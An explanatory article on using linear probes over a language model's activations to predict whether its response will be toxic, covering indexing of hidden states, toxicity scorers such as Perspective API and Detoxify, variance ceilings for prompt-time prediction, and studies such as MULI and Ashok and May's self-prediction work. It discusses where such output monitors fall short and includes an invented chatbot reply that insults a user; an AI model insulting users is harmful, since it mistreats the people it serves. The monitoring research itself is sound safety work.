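# Predicting the toxicity of a language model's response from its activations during generation

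## Toxicity, activations and the moment of measurement

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some of that text is toxic, meaning rude, hateful, threatening or sexually explicit. Developers mostly check for toxicity by passing the finished text to a separate classifier, which returns a score between 0 and 1. Researchers have also looked for it in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. They train a small classifier, called a probe, on these numbers and leave the model unchanged.

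Many probes measure activations just after the model has processed the prompt, so they could warn of a toxic reply before any of it is generated. But toxicity is a property of the reply, and the prompt can be a poor guide to it. Judging the reply by the prompt's tone would give the wrong answer in both of these invented exchanges. In the first, a user asks a chatbot when the library closes, and it answers, "It closes at six, idiot." In the second, a user calls the chatbot a useless heap of junk and demands help with a spreadsheet formula, and it courteously explains that a bracket is missing.

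### How a response comes into being

The model processes the whole prompt in one pass, called prefill. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer in a stack then computes a new vector for every token position. The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation, or hidden state. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses 2,048 numbers per vector and 29 vectors per position, one for the input and one for each of 28 layers. An activation can depend only on the token at its own position and the tokens before it.

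At the last prompt position the pass ends in a choice. A linear projection turns the top-layer state there into a score for each token in the vocabulary, the scores become probabilities, and the software draws the first response token from them. It then feeds that token back into the model, which computes new activations at the new position, and these give the probabilities for the second token. *ForeSight* (2026), a paper on early warning of harmful output, writes the loop as

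yₜ ~ p( · | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and yₜ is response token number t. The draw is usually random. One prompt, with one fixed set of prompt activations, can therefore lead to a polite reply on one run and a rude one on the next, which limits what any reading of the prompt can reveal.

The indexing convention from here on is that hₜ stands for the state at the position of yₜ, after the model has taken yₜ in. The state at the last prompt position is h₀. So h₀ selects the first response token, and each later hₜ selects yₜ₊₁. With every word and punctuation mark as one token, the library reply unfolds like this:

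| State | Text the model has taken in | Token the state selects |
|---|---|---|
| h₀ | the prompt | It |
| h₁ | the prompt, then "It" | closes |
| h₂ | the prompt, then "It closes" | at |
| h₃ | the prompt, then "It closes at" | six |
| h₄ | the prompt, then "It closes at six" | , |
| h₅ | the prompt, then "It closes at six," | idiot |
| h₆ | the prompt, then "It closes at six, idiot" | . |

The onset of toxicity, the first point at which the text becomes toxic, is the sixth token. A probe that flags toxicity at h₅ has predicted the insult, while one that flags it only at h₆ has detected a word already in the text. An indexing error of one position is therefore enough to make detection look like prediction.

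Papers differ by one position. *ForeSight* follows the convention above and predicts from h₁, so its predictor already has information from one response token. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) counts positions through the prompt and response together. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) collect states "at each generation step" and average them over up to 64 generated tokens. The step that generates y₁ uses h₀, so it is unclear from this description whether the average includes one prompt state. Including it hardly matters over 64 tokens, but it decides the result for a claim about the first token. Software for chat models usually appends formatting markers to the user's message, so h₀ is then the state at a marker that opens the reply, not at the user's last word.

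Activations up to and including h₀ are prompt-time activations, and those from h₁ onward are generation-time activations. Researchers can recover the same generation-time activations afterward, apart from rounding, by running the finished response through the model in one pass, because no activation depends on later text. This method, called forced decoding, works equally well on text that the model did not write.

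### Probes and their marks

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

z = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is the constant. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts the score z into a probability. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a score of 2 becomes about 0.88. One can picture w as a direction in the space of activations and z as a measure of how far along it an activation lies. Training adjusts w and b on labelled examples. The usual penalty, binary cross-entropy, is −log σ(z) for a toxic example and −log(1 − σ(z)) for a non-toxic one, so it is largest for confident mistakes. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) trains a probe of this form on states from before the first response token, with harmful and benign examples in place of toxic and non-toxic ones.

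The classifier is simple because a large one could work out toxicity itself from raw traces of the words. If a weighted sum is enough, the information must already be in the activation in an accessible form. Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2026) rely on this reasoning in *Aligned Probing*, where they fit linear probes to toxicity scores and use the correlation between predicted and actual scores to measure how strongly a model encodes toxicity. Even a linear probe can fit chance patterns in the sample when it has thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* guards against this by compressing each activation to 16 numbers and testing the probe on examples outside its training data.

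The most common metric for a probe is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen toxic response higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working monitor needs one, and the threshold determines its false-positive rate, the share of non-toxic responses it flags. Even a low false-positive rate can make most alarms false when toxic responses are rare. If 10 responses in 1,000 are toxic and a probe catches 9 of them at a false-positive rate of 5 percent, it will also flag about 50 of the 990 others, so roughly five alarms in six are false.

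### Who decides what is toxic

A probe learns from labels that an outside source assigns to the text. For most of the past decade, those labels came from Perspective API, a free online service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion. Besides this main attribute, it lists severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content.

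That makes seven attributes, but studies commonly use six, and not always the same six. Hartmann and colleagues scored texts for everything on the list except sexually explicit content. Waldis and colleagues include sexually explicit content but omit severe toxicity. An average over "the six attributes" can therefore cover different attributes in different studies.

The meaning of a single score is also unsettled. Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion, describes the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the attribute, so a score of 0.8 means that eight in ten people would call the comment toxic. On that reading, a high score indicates agreement among readers, not severity. Hartmann and colleagues reject this reading because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic. A score therefore reflects confidence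 under an even split, which ordinary text does not resemble. It is safest to treat the scores as a ranking and the common cut-off of 0.5 as a convention.

The most widely used open alternative is Detoxify, a set of classifiers that anyone can download and keep unchanged. Wehner and Fritz label their responses with the version built on RoBERTa, a language model designed for analysing text, and count a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. Detoxify's makers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity and is not fully independent of Perspective.

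Human judges remain the standard for checking both. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) rated 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs by hand. Their ratings agreed with Perspective's on 88 percent of the documents but only 80 percent of the outputs, so Perspective was less reliable on machine-written text, the kind whose toxicity probes are meant to predict.

Toxicity is also narrower than harmful content. A politely worded recipe for a nerve agent is harmful but scores near zero for rudeness, while "It closes at six, idiot" is toxic but endangers nobody. Google Cloud's *Moderate text*, a commercial product, similarly separates "Toxic" content from "Violent" content, which includes descriptions of violence. Hartmann and colleagues found studies that use a toxicity score to answer questions about the safety of language models in general without acknowledging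 the difference. Conversely, *ForeSight* and *Learning to Stay Safe* deal with harmfulness, so their results may not carry over to rudeness.

### RealToxicityPrompts and the worst of 25

Gehman and colleagues built the dataset that much of this research uses. They used Perspective to select 100,000 sentences from a large collection of English web pages, with 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They split each sentence in half, using the first half (about 12 tokens on average) as the prompt and keeping the second as the human-written continuation. About 22,000 of the prompts are toxic on their own. The toxicity of the two halves is almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.08, because the offensive part is usually in only one half.

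To test a model, the researcher samples 25 continuations of each prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest score. The expected maximum toxicity is the mean of these highest scores over all prompts. For GPT-2, Gehman and colleagues measured 0.75 on toxic prompts and 0.51 on non-toxic ones. They also found that at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or higher for 88 percent of the toxic prompts and 48 percent of the non-toxic ones.

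The last figure is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, so GPT-2 responds to non-toxic prompts with toxic text far less than half the time. If all non-toxic prompts carried the same risk, a 2.6 percent chance per continuation would be enough to produce it, since 1 − 0.974²⁵ is about 0.48. Expected maximum toxicity describes the highest toxicity a prompt is likely to produce in 25 continuations. That makes it a reasonable target for a probe on prompt activations, which all 25 continuations share. A generation-time probe needs a separate score for each response, and expected maximum toxicity can't provide one because most of the 25 responses may be harmless.

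Waldis and colleagues repeated the measurement on a subset of 22,000 prompts with six newer models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For general toxicity, they report 0.67 on toxic prompts and 0.38 on non-toxic ones. Averaged over their six attributes, the figures are 0.61 and 0.25. Models may have become less toxic since GPT-2, but Perspective also changed in the meantime.

### The end of Perspective API

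*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured how much Perspective's scores changed in the early years by rescoring the same RealToxicityPrompts texts in February 2023. The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The score for a prompt about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, dropped from 0.87 to 0.01. Rescoring the stored outputs of 37 models in a public benchmark also changed their ranking. Jigsaw had retrained the classifier without publishing version numbers, so nobody could request the earlier version.

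No version of Perspective will be available after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The service is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw stopped taking requests for new access or larger quotas in February and will not provide direct help with migration.

Hartmann and colleagues preserved what they could of Perspective's scores. Between May and August 2026 they used it to score 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts and the data of *Aligned Probing*, and released the scores. Researchers can use this archive to train a probe on a fixed set of old labels or to compare a replacement scorer with Perspective on identical texts, but not to score new text. Anyone who repeats an older study of generation-time activations by sampling new responses will have to label them with a different scorer, and the results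 will not be directly comparable with the published ones.

### Registering, forecasting, causing

A probe that separates toxic from non-toxic cases can support three different claims, depending on where its activations come from and what the experimenter does with them.

The most modest claim is that activations *register* toxicity in text already written. In the library reply, this means that they reflect the toxicity at h₆ or later. *When Do Model Internals Help?* tests probes of this kind, which receive the complete prompt and response, though it tests them for unsafe content. Registering toxicity can be useful, for instance in a monitor that needs little compute and no second model. But the evidence is already in the text, so the natural comparison is a text-only baseline, a classifier that receives the same words and none of the activations.

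To *forecast* toxicity, a probe must detect the signal before the onset, at h₅ or earlier in the example. Every successful prediction from h₀ is a forecast, because no response exists yet. Later in the response, the experimenter has to make sure that the prefix, the part written so far, is still clean. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) shows one way to do this, which is to record the probe's score at the end of a safe prefix before sampling eight continuations for a separate judge model to label safe or unsafe. The score can't depend on unsafe text that hasn't been written yet. It may still depend entirely on the wording of the prefix, since "You are such a" is clean but suggests that an insult will follow, so the text-only baseline matters here too.

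Neither kind of success shows that the activations cause toxicity. A direction w can track rudeness even if the model's later computations don't use it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* treats whether a model uses the direction a probe has found as a separate question from how accurate the probe is. To test whether the model uses w, an experimenter has to intervene by pushing the activations along or against w during generation, keeping the prompt the same, and checking whether the replies become more or less toxic.

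## What a prompt can reveal about a response not yet written

Let X be a prompt drawn from some population, and let T be the toxicity of the model's response. T can be a score from 0 to 1, or a label that is 1 for toxic and 0 for non-toxic. The model computes its prompt activations from X alone, so any prompt-time probe's prediction is a function of X.

The response also depends on the random sampling of its tokens, which Kolaitis and Sengupta's *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) identifies as the only step that involves chance. A random number generator makes each draw, starting from a number called the seed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that accepts a separate seed with every request, so that even a sampled response can be reproduced. The prompt and the seed together determine the response, but the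 prompt activations contain no information about the seed.

### The best possible prediction

The best prediction from X is E[T | X], the average toxicity of all the responses the model might give to that prompt, weighted by their probabilities. If a probe outputs some other function g(X), its mean squared error has two parts:

E[(T − g(X))²] = E[Var(T | X)] + E[(E[T | X] − g(X))²]

The first part is the spread among responses to the same prompt, and no choice of g changes it. The second part is zero only if g(X) equals E[T | X]. A probe that ignored the prompt and always predicted the overall average would have an error of Var(T), which the law of total variance splits in a similar way:

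Var(T) = Var(E[T | X]) + E[Var(T | X)]

The first term is the variation between prompts and the second the variation within them. The share of variance that a probe explains is the fraction of Var(T) it removes from the error. For a prompt-time probe that share is at most

Var(E[T | X]) / Var(T).

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies the same law to benchmark scores, with questions in place of prompts and correctness in place of toxicity. In comparisons between two models, Wang found that variation among answers to the same question typically exceeded variation between questions. This finding does not give the ceiling for a single model, because comparing two models on the same questions cancels much of the difference in difficulty.

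A probe could fall short of this ceiling if the model lost part of the prompt in computing h₀, the state at the last prompt position. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that this almost never happens. In a standard text-generating transformer with randomly initialised weights, smooth activation functions and ordinary gradient training, two different prompts lead to different last-position states with probability one. Billions of comparisons on six models found no two prompts with the same state. Deliberately coarse rounding of the numbers can break the guarantee, but otherwise h₀ determines the prompt, so some function of h₀ equals E[T | X]. The theorem doesn't establish that this function is linear or that anyone can find it.

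### Three prompts

Suppose that users send only three prompts, all equally often, and that the model's responses to them are toxic 5, 30 and 80 percent of the time. With 100 responses to each, the counts are:

| Prompt | Toxic responses | Non-toxic responses |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 95 |
| B | 30 | 70 |
| C | 80 | 20 |
| All | 115 | 185 |

The overall rate is 115/300, or 0.383, so Var(T) = 0.383 × 0.617 = 0.236. The variance of the three rates around their mean is 0.097. A perfect prompt-time probe would output exactly 0.05, 0.30 and 0.80, and so explain 0.097/0.236, or 41 percent of the variance. The other 59 percent is variation among responses to the same prompt. The corresponding limit on the correlation between predicted and actual toxicity, the measure Waldis and colleagues report, is the square root of 0.41, about 0.64.

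Pairing each toxic response with each non-toxic one gives 115 × 185 = 21,275 pairs for the AUROC. The toxic response comes from the riskier prompt in 30 × 95 + 80 × (95 + 70) = 16,050 of them. In another 4,175 pairs, both responses come from the same prompt and have the same score, so each pair counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 18,137.5/21,275, or 0.85. No other function of the prompt can give a higher AUROC.

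With an AUROC of 0.85, the probe might be useful for choosing which prompts to handle with care, but it can't distinguish a toxic response to prompt B from a harmless one. It gives every response to the same prompt the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 in a within-prompt comparison, which ranks several responses to one prompt.

The ceiling also depends on the choice of prompts. Without prompt C, the same perfect probe on the same model explains only 11 percent of the variance, and its AUROC drops to 0.72. A test set that mixes very tame prompts with very provocative ones will inflate the scores of any prompt-time probe.

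At the other extreme, if GPT-2 had the same 2.6 percent risk of a toxic continuation on every non-toxic prompt in RealToxicityPrompts, as the previous section supposed, E[T | X] would be constant and a prompt-time probe would explain none of the variation in toxicity. The risks surely differ between prompts, but the published figure for 25 continuations is not enough to work out by how much.

Measuring the ceiling for a real model requires several rollouts per prompt, where a rollout is one sampled continuation of a fixed starting text. The raw estimate is still too high, because sampling noise makes the prompt averages differ more than they should. With k rollouts per prompt, this noise adds E[Var(T | X)]/k to the variance of the averages. In the example, the estimated ceiling would be about 53 percent with five rollouts per prompt and 43 percent with 25.

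*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measures how much outcomes vary between runs, though for refusals of harmful requests and not for toxicity. Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts through four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once in the 20 runs for 18 to 28 percent of the prompts. At temperature 1.0 alone, it changed across the five seeds for 13 to 24 percent. Most of these prompts therefore got the same label every time, so in principle that label could have been predicted from the prompt.

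Even when a prompt can't be used to predict the outcome, it can help predict how uncertain that outcome is. Among requests for copyrighted text, 89 percent were unstable by Larsen's criterion, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed, while none of the self-harm prompts were. A classifier using only surface features such as word count could partly predict which prompts would be unstable, with an AUROC of 0.73.

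### The value of a prefix

Once the model starts writing, more evidence becomes available. The prefix value is the expected toxicity of the finished response, given the prompt and the first t response tokens:

Vₜ = E[T | X, y₁, …, yₜ]

Vₜ starts at E[T | X] and, if the scorer's judgement depends only on the text, ends at T. In between, Vₜ is the best possible prediction from hₜ, or from all the states up to hₜ, because the model computes these states from the same prompt and tokens. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, define the same quantity for safe rather than toxic outcomes and estimate it with a probe on hidden states.

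The value just before a token is the average of the values that could follow it, weighted by the probability of each token w:

Vₜ = Σ p(w | X, y₁, …, yₜ) · Vₜ₊₁(w)

So the expected change in Vₜ is always zero, which makes Vₜ a martingale. An individual response can become more or less likely to be toxic as the model generates it, but at every token the average of Vₜ over all responses equals the overall toxicity rate.

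Suppose that 75 percent of responses to prompt B open with "Sure" and the rest with "Ugh", and that 10 percent of the "Sure" responses and 90 percent of the "Ugh" responses end up toxic. The value is 0.30 before the first token and either 0.10 or 0.90 after it, but the average is still 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.30. Within prompt B, a probe on h₁ can reach an AUROC of 0.86, up from 0.5 one token earlier. Even if the first token is uninformative for prompts A and C, the share of variance that a perfect probe explains across all three prompts rises from 41 to 58 percent.

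It can never fall, as applying the law of total variance to one more token shows:

Var(Vₜ₊₁) = Var(Vₜ) + E[Var(Vₜ₊₁ | X, y₁, …, yₜ)]

The last term is an average of variances, so it can't be negative. Over the whole response, these terms add up to exactly the variance that the prompt leaves unexplained, and a token contributes more if it typically changes the value more.

The best achievable accuracy rises with token position for any model and any property of the response, so a rising accuracy curve is not a discovery in itself. A real probe can still get worse later in the response, for instance if it was trained only on early positions. The average risk can also drift if the responses are not on-policy, meaning the probed model did not write them. It also drifts if a study keeps only the responses that are still clean at token t. Discarding those that have already turned toxic removes the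 highest values, so the average risk of the rest tends to fall.

The value need not change gradually. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled GPT-3.5's continuations at each token of its answers. On one factual question, the right answer remained the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the distribution suddenly concentrated on a wrong one. They also found that such a shift could occur at a punctuation mark or a space. If toxicity sometimes arises in this way, even a perfect probe would give no warning of the jump, because the prefix's value already includes everything the prefix implies about the next token.

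The martingale property also limits false alarms. For a prompt with a 5 percent risk, at most 0.05/0.9, or 5.6 percent, of the responses can ever reach a prefix value of 0.9. At most a tenth of those end up harmless, so at most about 0.6 percent of the harmless responses to that prompt ever reach 0.9. Einbinder and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind and use it to control how often their method interferes with responses that would have been safe. They note that the bound applies to the true value and may fail for an estimate. A probe that reaches 0.9 on 3 percent of the harmless responses to such a prompt is therefore not measuring the prefix value, even if its AUROC is high.

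### When the prompt fixes the response

Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the highest-scoring token instead of sampling, so the prompt determines the whole response and its toxicity. Var(T | X) is then zero, and the ceiling for a prompt-time probe rises to 100 percent.

Real systems only approximate this. Even at temperature 0, where decoding is greedy, the labels for Larsen's models differed across seeds on 5 to 12 percent of the prompts. Some of these changes came from the judge. The rest probably came from tiny numerical differences, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), attributes most of the variation in online services to server load, which changes how many requests the hardware processes together. LMSYS removed this source of variation, but this made its system run about 34 percent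 slower on average.

With exact greedy decoding, everything about the response can in principle be predicted from the prompt's activations. A probe of unlimited power could reconstruct the prompt from them, run the model on it and score the result. Its prediction would be perfect but pointless, since making it would require generating the response. Nikolaou and colleagues have an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the states at all positions in one layer, but they leave open how to do this efficiently from the last state alone. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise treats prompt recovery as a problem with a single correct answer that is hard to compute.

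A practical probe fails either because the model has not yet done the computation that determines the outcome, or because the activations contain the result in a form that a simple probe can't decode.

The first reason has a basis in complexity theory. A single pass runs through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can build on one another. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves, under standard conjectures, that a model can get past this limit by writing intermediate tokens, because each token it feeds back allows further steps. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a number of tokens that grows only with the logarithm of the input length adds little, while one that grows in proportion to the length adds considerably more. For example, in a 2021 experiment cited in *When Chain-of-Thought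 Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6 percent of a set of school mathematics problems when it wrote out its steps, and 5.2 percent when trained to answer directly.

Suppose a user asks the model to work through a long calculation and to insult him if the result is a prime number. Greedy decoding fixes the outcome in advance, but h₀ may contain no information about it that a probe could use, because the model finds the result only by writing out the steps. A more ordinary case is a long story in which a foul-mouthed character appears in the third paragraph because of something in the second. The theorems concern problems that are hard in a precise sense and do not establish how often everyday toxicity depends on intermediate text in this way.

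Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, make a similar argument about models that explain before they answer. If the explanation influences the answer, they write, the prompt's activations will sometimes hold too little information to determine the answer. This is true for sampled responses, but under greedy decoding it is true only of information that a limited probe can use. They also found that their prompt-time probes did worse when the output was longer, as one would expect if more of the work remained, but the correlation was only about −0.06.

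### What activations add to the text

The argument that limits prompt-time probes also applies to generation-time activations. The model computes hₜ from the prompt and the first t response tokens, so with the weights fixed, hₜ holds no information about T that this text lacks. The prefix value is therefore the upper limit for both a probe on hₜ and a classifier that receives only the text. The text must include everything the model has received, such as developer instructions that the user never sees.

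In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved that the activations of BERT, an earlier language model, contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammatical properties as the sentence itself. By the data-processing inequality, no computation on data can increase the information the data carry about something else, so the activations can't contain more than the sentence. They also contain no less, because different sentences produce different activations. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the useful quantity to study is how easily a probe can extract the information.

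In their own measurements, BERT's activations predicted parts of speech better than simple word vectors, which ignore context, in only five of eleven languages. In several others, the activations appeared to contain less information than the word vectors because the training data was limited, although the true amount cannot be lower. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) offers a measure for learners with finite data, under which the data-processing inequality need not hold.

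Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already defined information relative to a reader of limited ability. Let F be the set of predictors that the reader may use, for example all linear probes, and let H_F be the lowest average log penalty that any of them achieves. The usable information that Z provides about T is then

I_F(Z → T) = H_F(T) − H_F(T | Z)

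where H_F(T) is the penalty without access to Z. If F contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If F contains only linear regressions, it becomes, up to scale, the share of variance explained. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same information as the decrypted one but is useless to a reader who can't break the code. Decryption creates usable information, and so can the layers of a language model. *Data Checklist* (2024) draws the same distinction between creating information and making it easier to use.

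The gain in usability could be large for toxicity, because the prefix value depends on how this model tends to continue the prefix. In the library reply from the previous section, the top-layer version of h₅ determines the probability that the next word is "idiot". A text classifier that receives "It closes at six," would have to learn from examples how often the model follows such words with an insult. Another model might rarely do so, and a classifier trained on the first model's responses would then overestimate the risk for the second.

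The other possible advantage is lower compute, since a probe needs no second model to process the text. Ease of reading and lower compute are the only advantages that activations can have over text, and both need to be measured. Ease of reading can be measured with the method in *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), which estimates how much usable information the activations add for a predictor that already has some baseline. For toxicity, the baseline would be the text alone.

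### Why a prompt-time probe misses

When a prompt-time probe gives a low score but the response is toxic, sampling more responses to the same prompt helps to find the cause. If the probe's score was 0.3 and 6 of 20 new responses are toxic, the score was accurate, and a better probe at h₀ would not have prevented the miss because it came from sampling.

If all 20 responses are toxic, the prompt made a toxic response nearly certain and the probe failed to detect this. A larger probe or a different layer may succeed at the same position. If neither does, but a simple probe succeeds a few tokens into the response, then probably either the model completed the relevant computation in between or the new tokens made the outcome obvious from the text.

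Training a probe on the wrong kind of label can produce the same pattern. If the labels describe the prompt, the probe learns to classify prompts rather than responses. All of Larsen's prompts were harmful, yet one model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused in 83 percent of its responses and fully complied in only 6 percent. A probe trained to recognise harmful prompts would flag all of them, so it would poorly predict how the model responds.

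Labels from single responses are noisy, but a probe can still learn accurate probabilities from them. If 30 percent of responses to a prompt are toxic, then over many examples the probe minimizes its cross-entropy loss by outputting 0.30. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, object to giving every prefix the label of the finished response, because this marks a neutral opening such as "The" as unsafe whenever the response later becomes unsafe. They instead label each prefix with the average score of 16 rollouts from four models. This reduces the noise, but the label measures the risk for that mix of models, which may differ from the risk for any one of them.

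With enough on-policy data, copied labels would also average out to the right value. They average to the wrong value when the data no longer reflect how often the model is toxic. Suppose that 5 percent of a model's responses are toxic and a researcher trains a probe on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic ones. At a prompt or an opening word that carries no information about the outcome, the probe will learn to predict a 50 percent risk, ten times the true rate. The error won't show up in its AUROC, because balancing the classes raises all the ideal scores without changing their order.

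## Experiments that predict from the prompt alone

Several teams have trained classifiers on prompt activations, and some report accuracies as high as 99 percent. Most studies label the prompt itself as harmful or harmless, so their accuracies don't directly measure how well the classifier predicts the response. A few label what the model went on to write.

### Predicting an answer before the model writes it

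The best evidence for prompt-time prediction comes from Ashok and May, whose labels describe the response. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to explain its reasoning before answering, and recorded the activation at the final prompt token in layer 18 of 32. They then used a linear probe on that activation to predict the answer that would come after the explanation. In one of their examples, a multiple-choice question about bone cells, the explanation opens with words that fit both options and reveals the answer only at the end of its first sentence. A probe that succeeds on this example therefore predicts the answer before a reader could infer it from the explanation.

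The tests covered 27 datasets in five tasks: multiple-choice questions, sentiment, topic, fact checking and toxicity detection. The probe's raw accuracy varied a lot between datasets, so Ashok and May used only its confident predictions. On validation data, they looked for the lowest confidence threshold above which at least 90 percent of the predictions matched the model's eventual answer. If the probe's confidence was above that threshold, the system returned its prediction without generating any text; otherwise, the model wrote out its explanation as usual.

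This reduced computation by 65 percent on average, but by only 4.7 percent on the least favourable dataset. Task accuracy rose by 0.46 percentage points on average and fell by 1.34 points at worst. The probe tended to mispredict the model's answer on questions the model got wrong, so some of its mispredictions were the correct answer.

Ashok and May's procedure picks a threshold that did well on the validation set, so accuracy on new data can fall below the 90 percent target. They call this conformal prediction, a term for a family of methods with guaranteed error rates. In one test, the probe had to predict whether the model would break a required data format. It made confident predictions for a little over 8 percent of cases on two datasets and for none on a third, and on one dataset only 84 percent of those predictions were right.

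Refusals were easier to predict. For 15 percent of the questions in one collection and 44 percent in another, both of which mix answerable and unanswerable questions, the probe confidently predicted whether the model would decline to answer. It did so for 83 percent of WildJailbreak, a collection of malicious and benign requests. More than 90 percent of these predictions were right.

Probes also transferred to new datasets. In the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, Ashok and May trained them on every dataset except the one under test. The average saving rose to 81 percent and the accuracy loss to 2.3 points, which suggests that the probes were overconfident on unfamiliar material. In a comparison of versions with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, larger models were easier to predict. On one dataset, probes applied to the first quarter of the question did little better than chance, and accuracy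 jumped at the final tokens of the prompt.

Longer outputs were slightly harder to predict, but prompt length made almost no difference. The probes failed completely to predict whether the model's multiple-choice answer would be wrong. Ashok and May suggest that a probe can't detect information the model lacks. That limit should matter less for toxicity, since rudeness can be recognised from the words alone.

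In the two toxicity datasets, the model is given a comment from an online discussion and asked to classify it as toxic or not. The probe predicts the model's classification, a word at the end of an explanation that may itself be civil. These experiments therefore don't yet show whether a probe can predict toxic responses.

The refusal experiment comes closer to predicting the response, because its label records whether the model complied. However, the instructions told the model to refuse malicious requests, which ties the response label to the prompt label. If the model follows those instructions 95 percent of the time, a probe that only recognises malicious prompts will be right about the response 95 percent of the time. We therefore can't tell from a probe's score whether it has learned to predict the response or only to recognise malicious prompts.

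### Toxic prompts and the scores for the first token

In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) labelled the prompt. Their detector, MULI, uses the logits, which are the model's scores for every candidate first response token. The model computes these from h₀ before the software draws a token, so MULI is a prompt-time method even though its inputs are about the response.

Hu and colleagues hypothesized that safety training raises the scores (logits) of words such as "Sorry" and "Cannot" after a toxic prompt, even when the model is going to comply. To test this, they took 100 toxic and 100 benign prompts, sampled 100 responses to each from Llama 2 and counted the refusals. A threshold on the refusal rate separated toxic from benign prompts with about 80 percent accuracy. A threshold on the logit for "Sorry" was equally accurate and required no generated responses.

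MULI extends this to the whole vocabulary. If pₖ is the probability of token k, its score is

z = Σ wₖ · norm(ln pₖ − ln(1 − pₖ)) + b

where norm rescales each token's log-odds to a standard mean and spread. Training penalises the absolute size of the weights, which pushes most of them to about zero and leaves a short list of informative tokens.

Hu and colleagues tested MULI on ToxicChat, a dataset of prompts from real conversations with chatbots. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, MULI caught 42.5 percent of the toxic prompts. Llama Guard, a separate moderation model, caught 5.3 percent, and OpenAI's moderation service caught 6.1 percent. The test set had 362 toxic and 4,721 benign prompts, so MULI caught 154 toxic prompts while wrongly flagging four or five benign ones. On a second dataset, MULI caught 66.9 percent, only slightly more than OpenAI's service at 63.7 percent. When Hu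 and colleagues trained MULI on one dataset and tested it on the other, the rate fell to between 31 and 34 percent.

About 7 percent of the ToxicChat test prompts are toxic. If one prompt in 1,000 were toxic, the same detector would catch about 425 toxic prompts per million and raise about 1,000 false alarms. About 30 percent of its alarms would then be correct, which is still useful for a method that takes almost no compute.

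MULI depends on the model's safety training. With the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, it caught 46 percent of toxic prompts at the same false-positive rate, but with GPT-2, which has no such training, it caught only 9 percent. It seems to detect mainly the model's tendency to refuse.

Hu and colleagues were ultimately interested in prompts that lead to harmful responses. They used prompt labels because earlier work had found that moderating the prompt alone worked about as well as moderating the prompt and response together. But a prompt and its response can differ in toxicity, as one of MULI's worst misses suggests. A user pastes in two biographies, one with an obscene remark about its subject, and asks only whether they name the same people, yes or no. The prompt is labeled toxic, and MULI gave it one of the lowest scores of any toxic prompt. The low score counts as an error because the label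 describes the prompt, but it probably predicted the response correctly.

*ForeSight* retrained MULI on response labels, to predict whether three judge models would agree that the full response was harmful. Across five benchmarks and two target models, MULI's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases caught, ranged from 40 to 66 out of 100. On ToxicChat, its accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B was 71 percent, compared with the 97 percent that Hu and colleagues had reported for prompt labels with the closely related Llama 3 8B.

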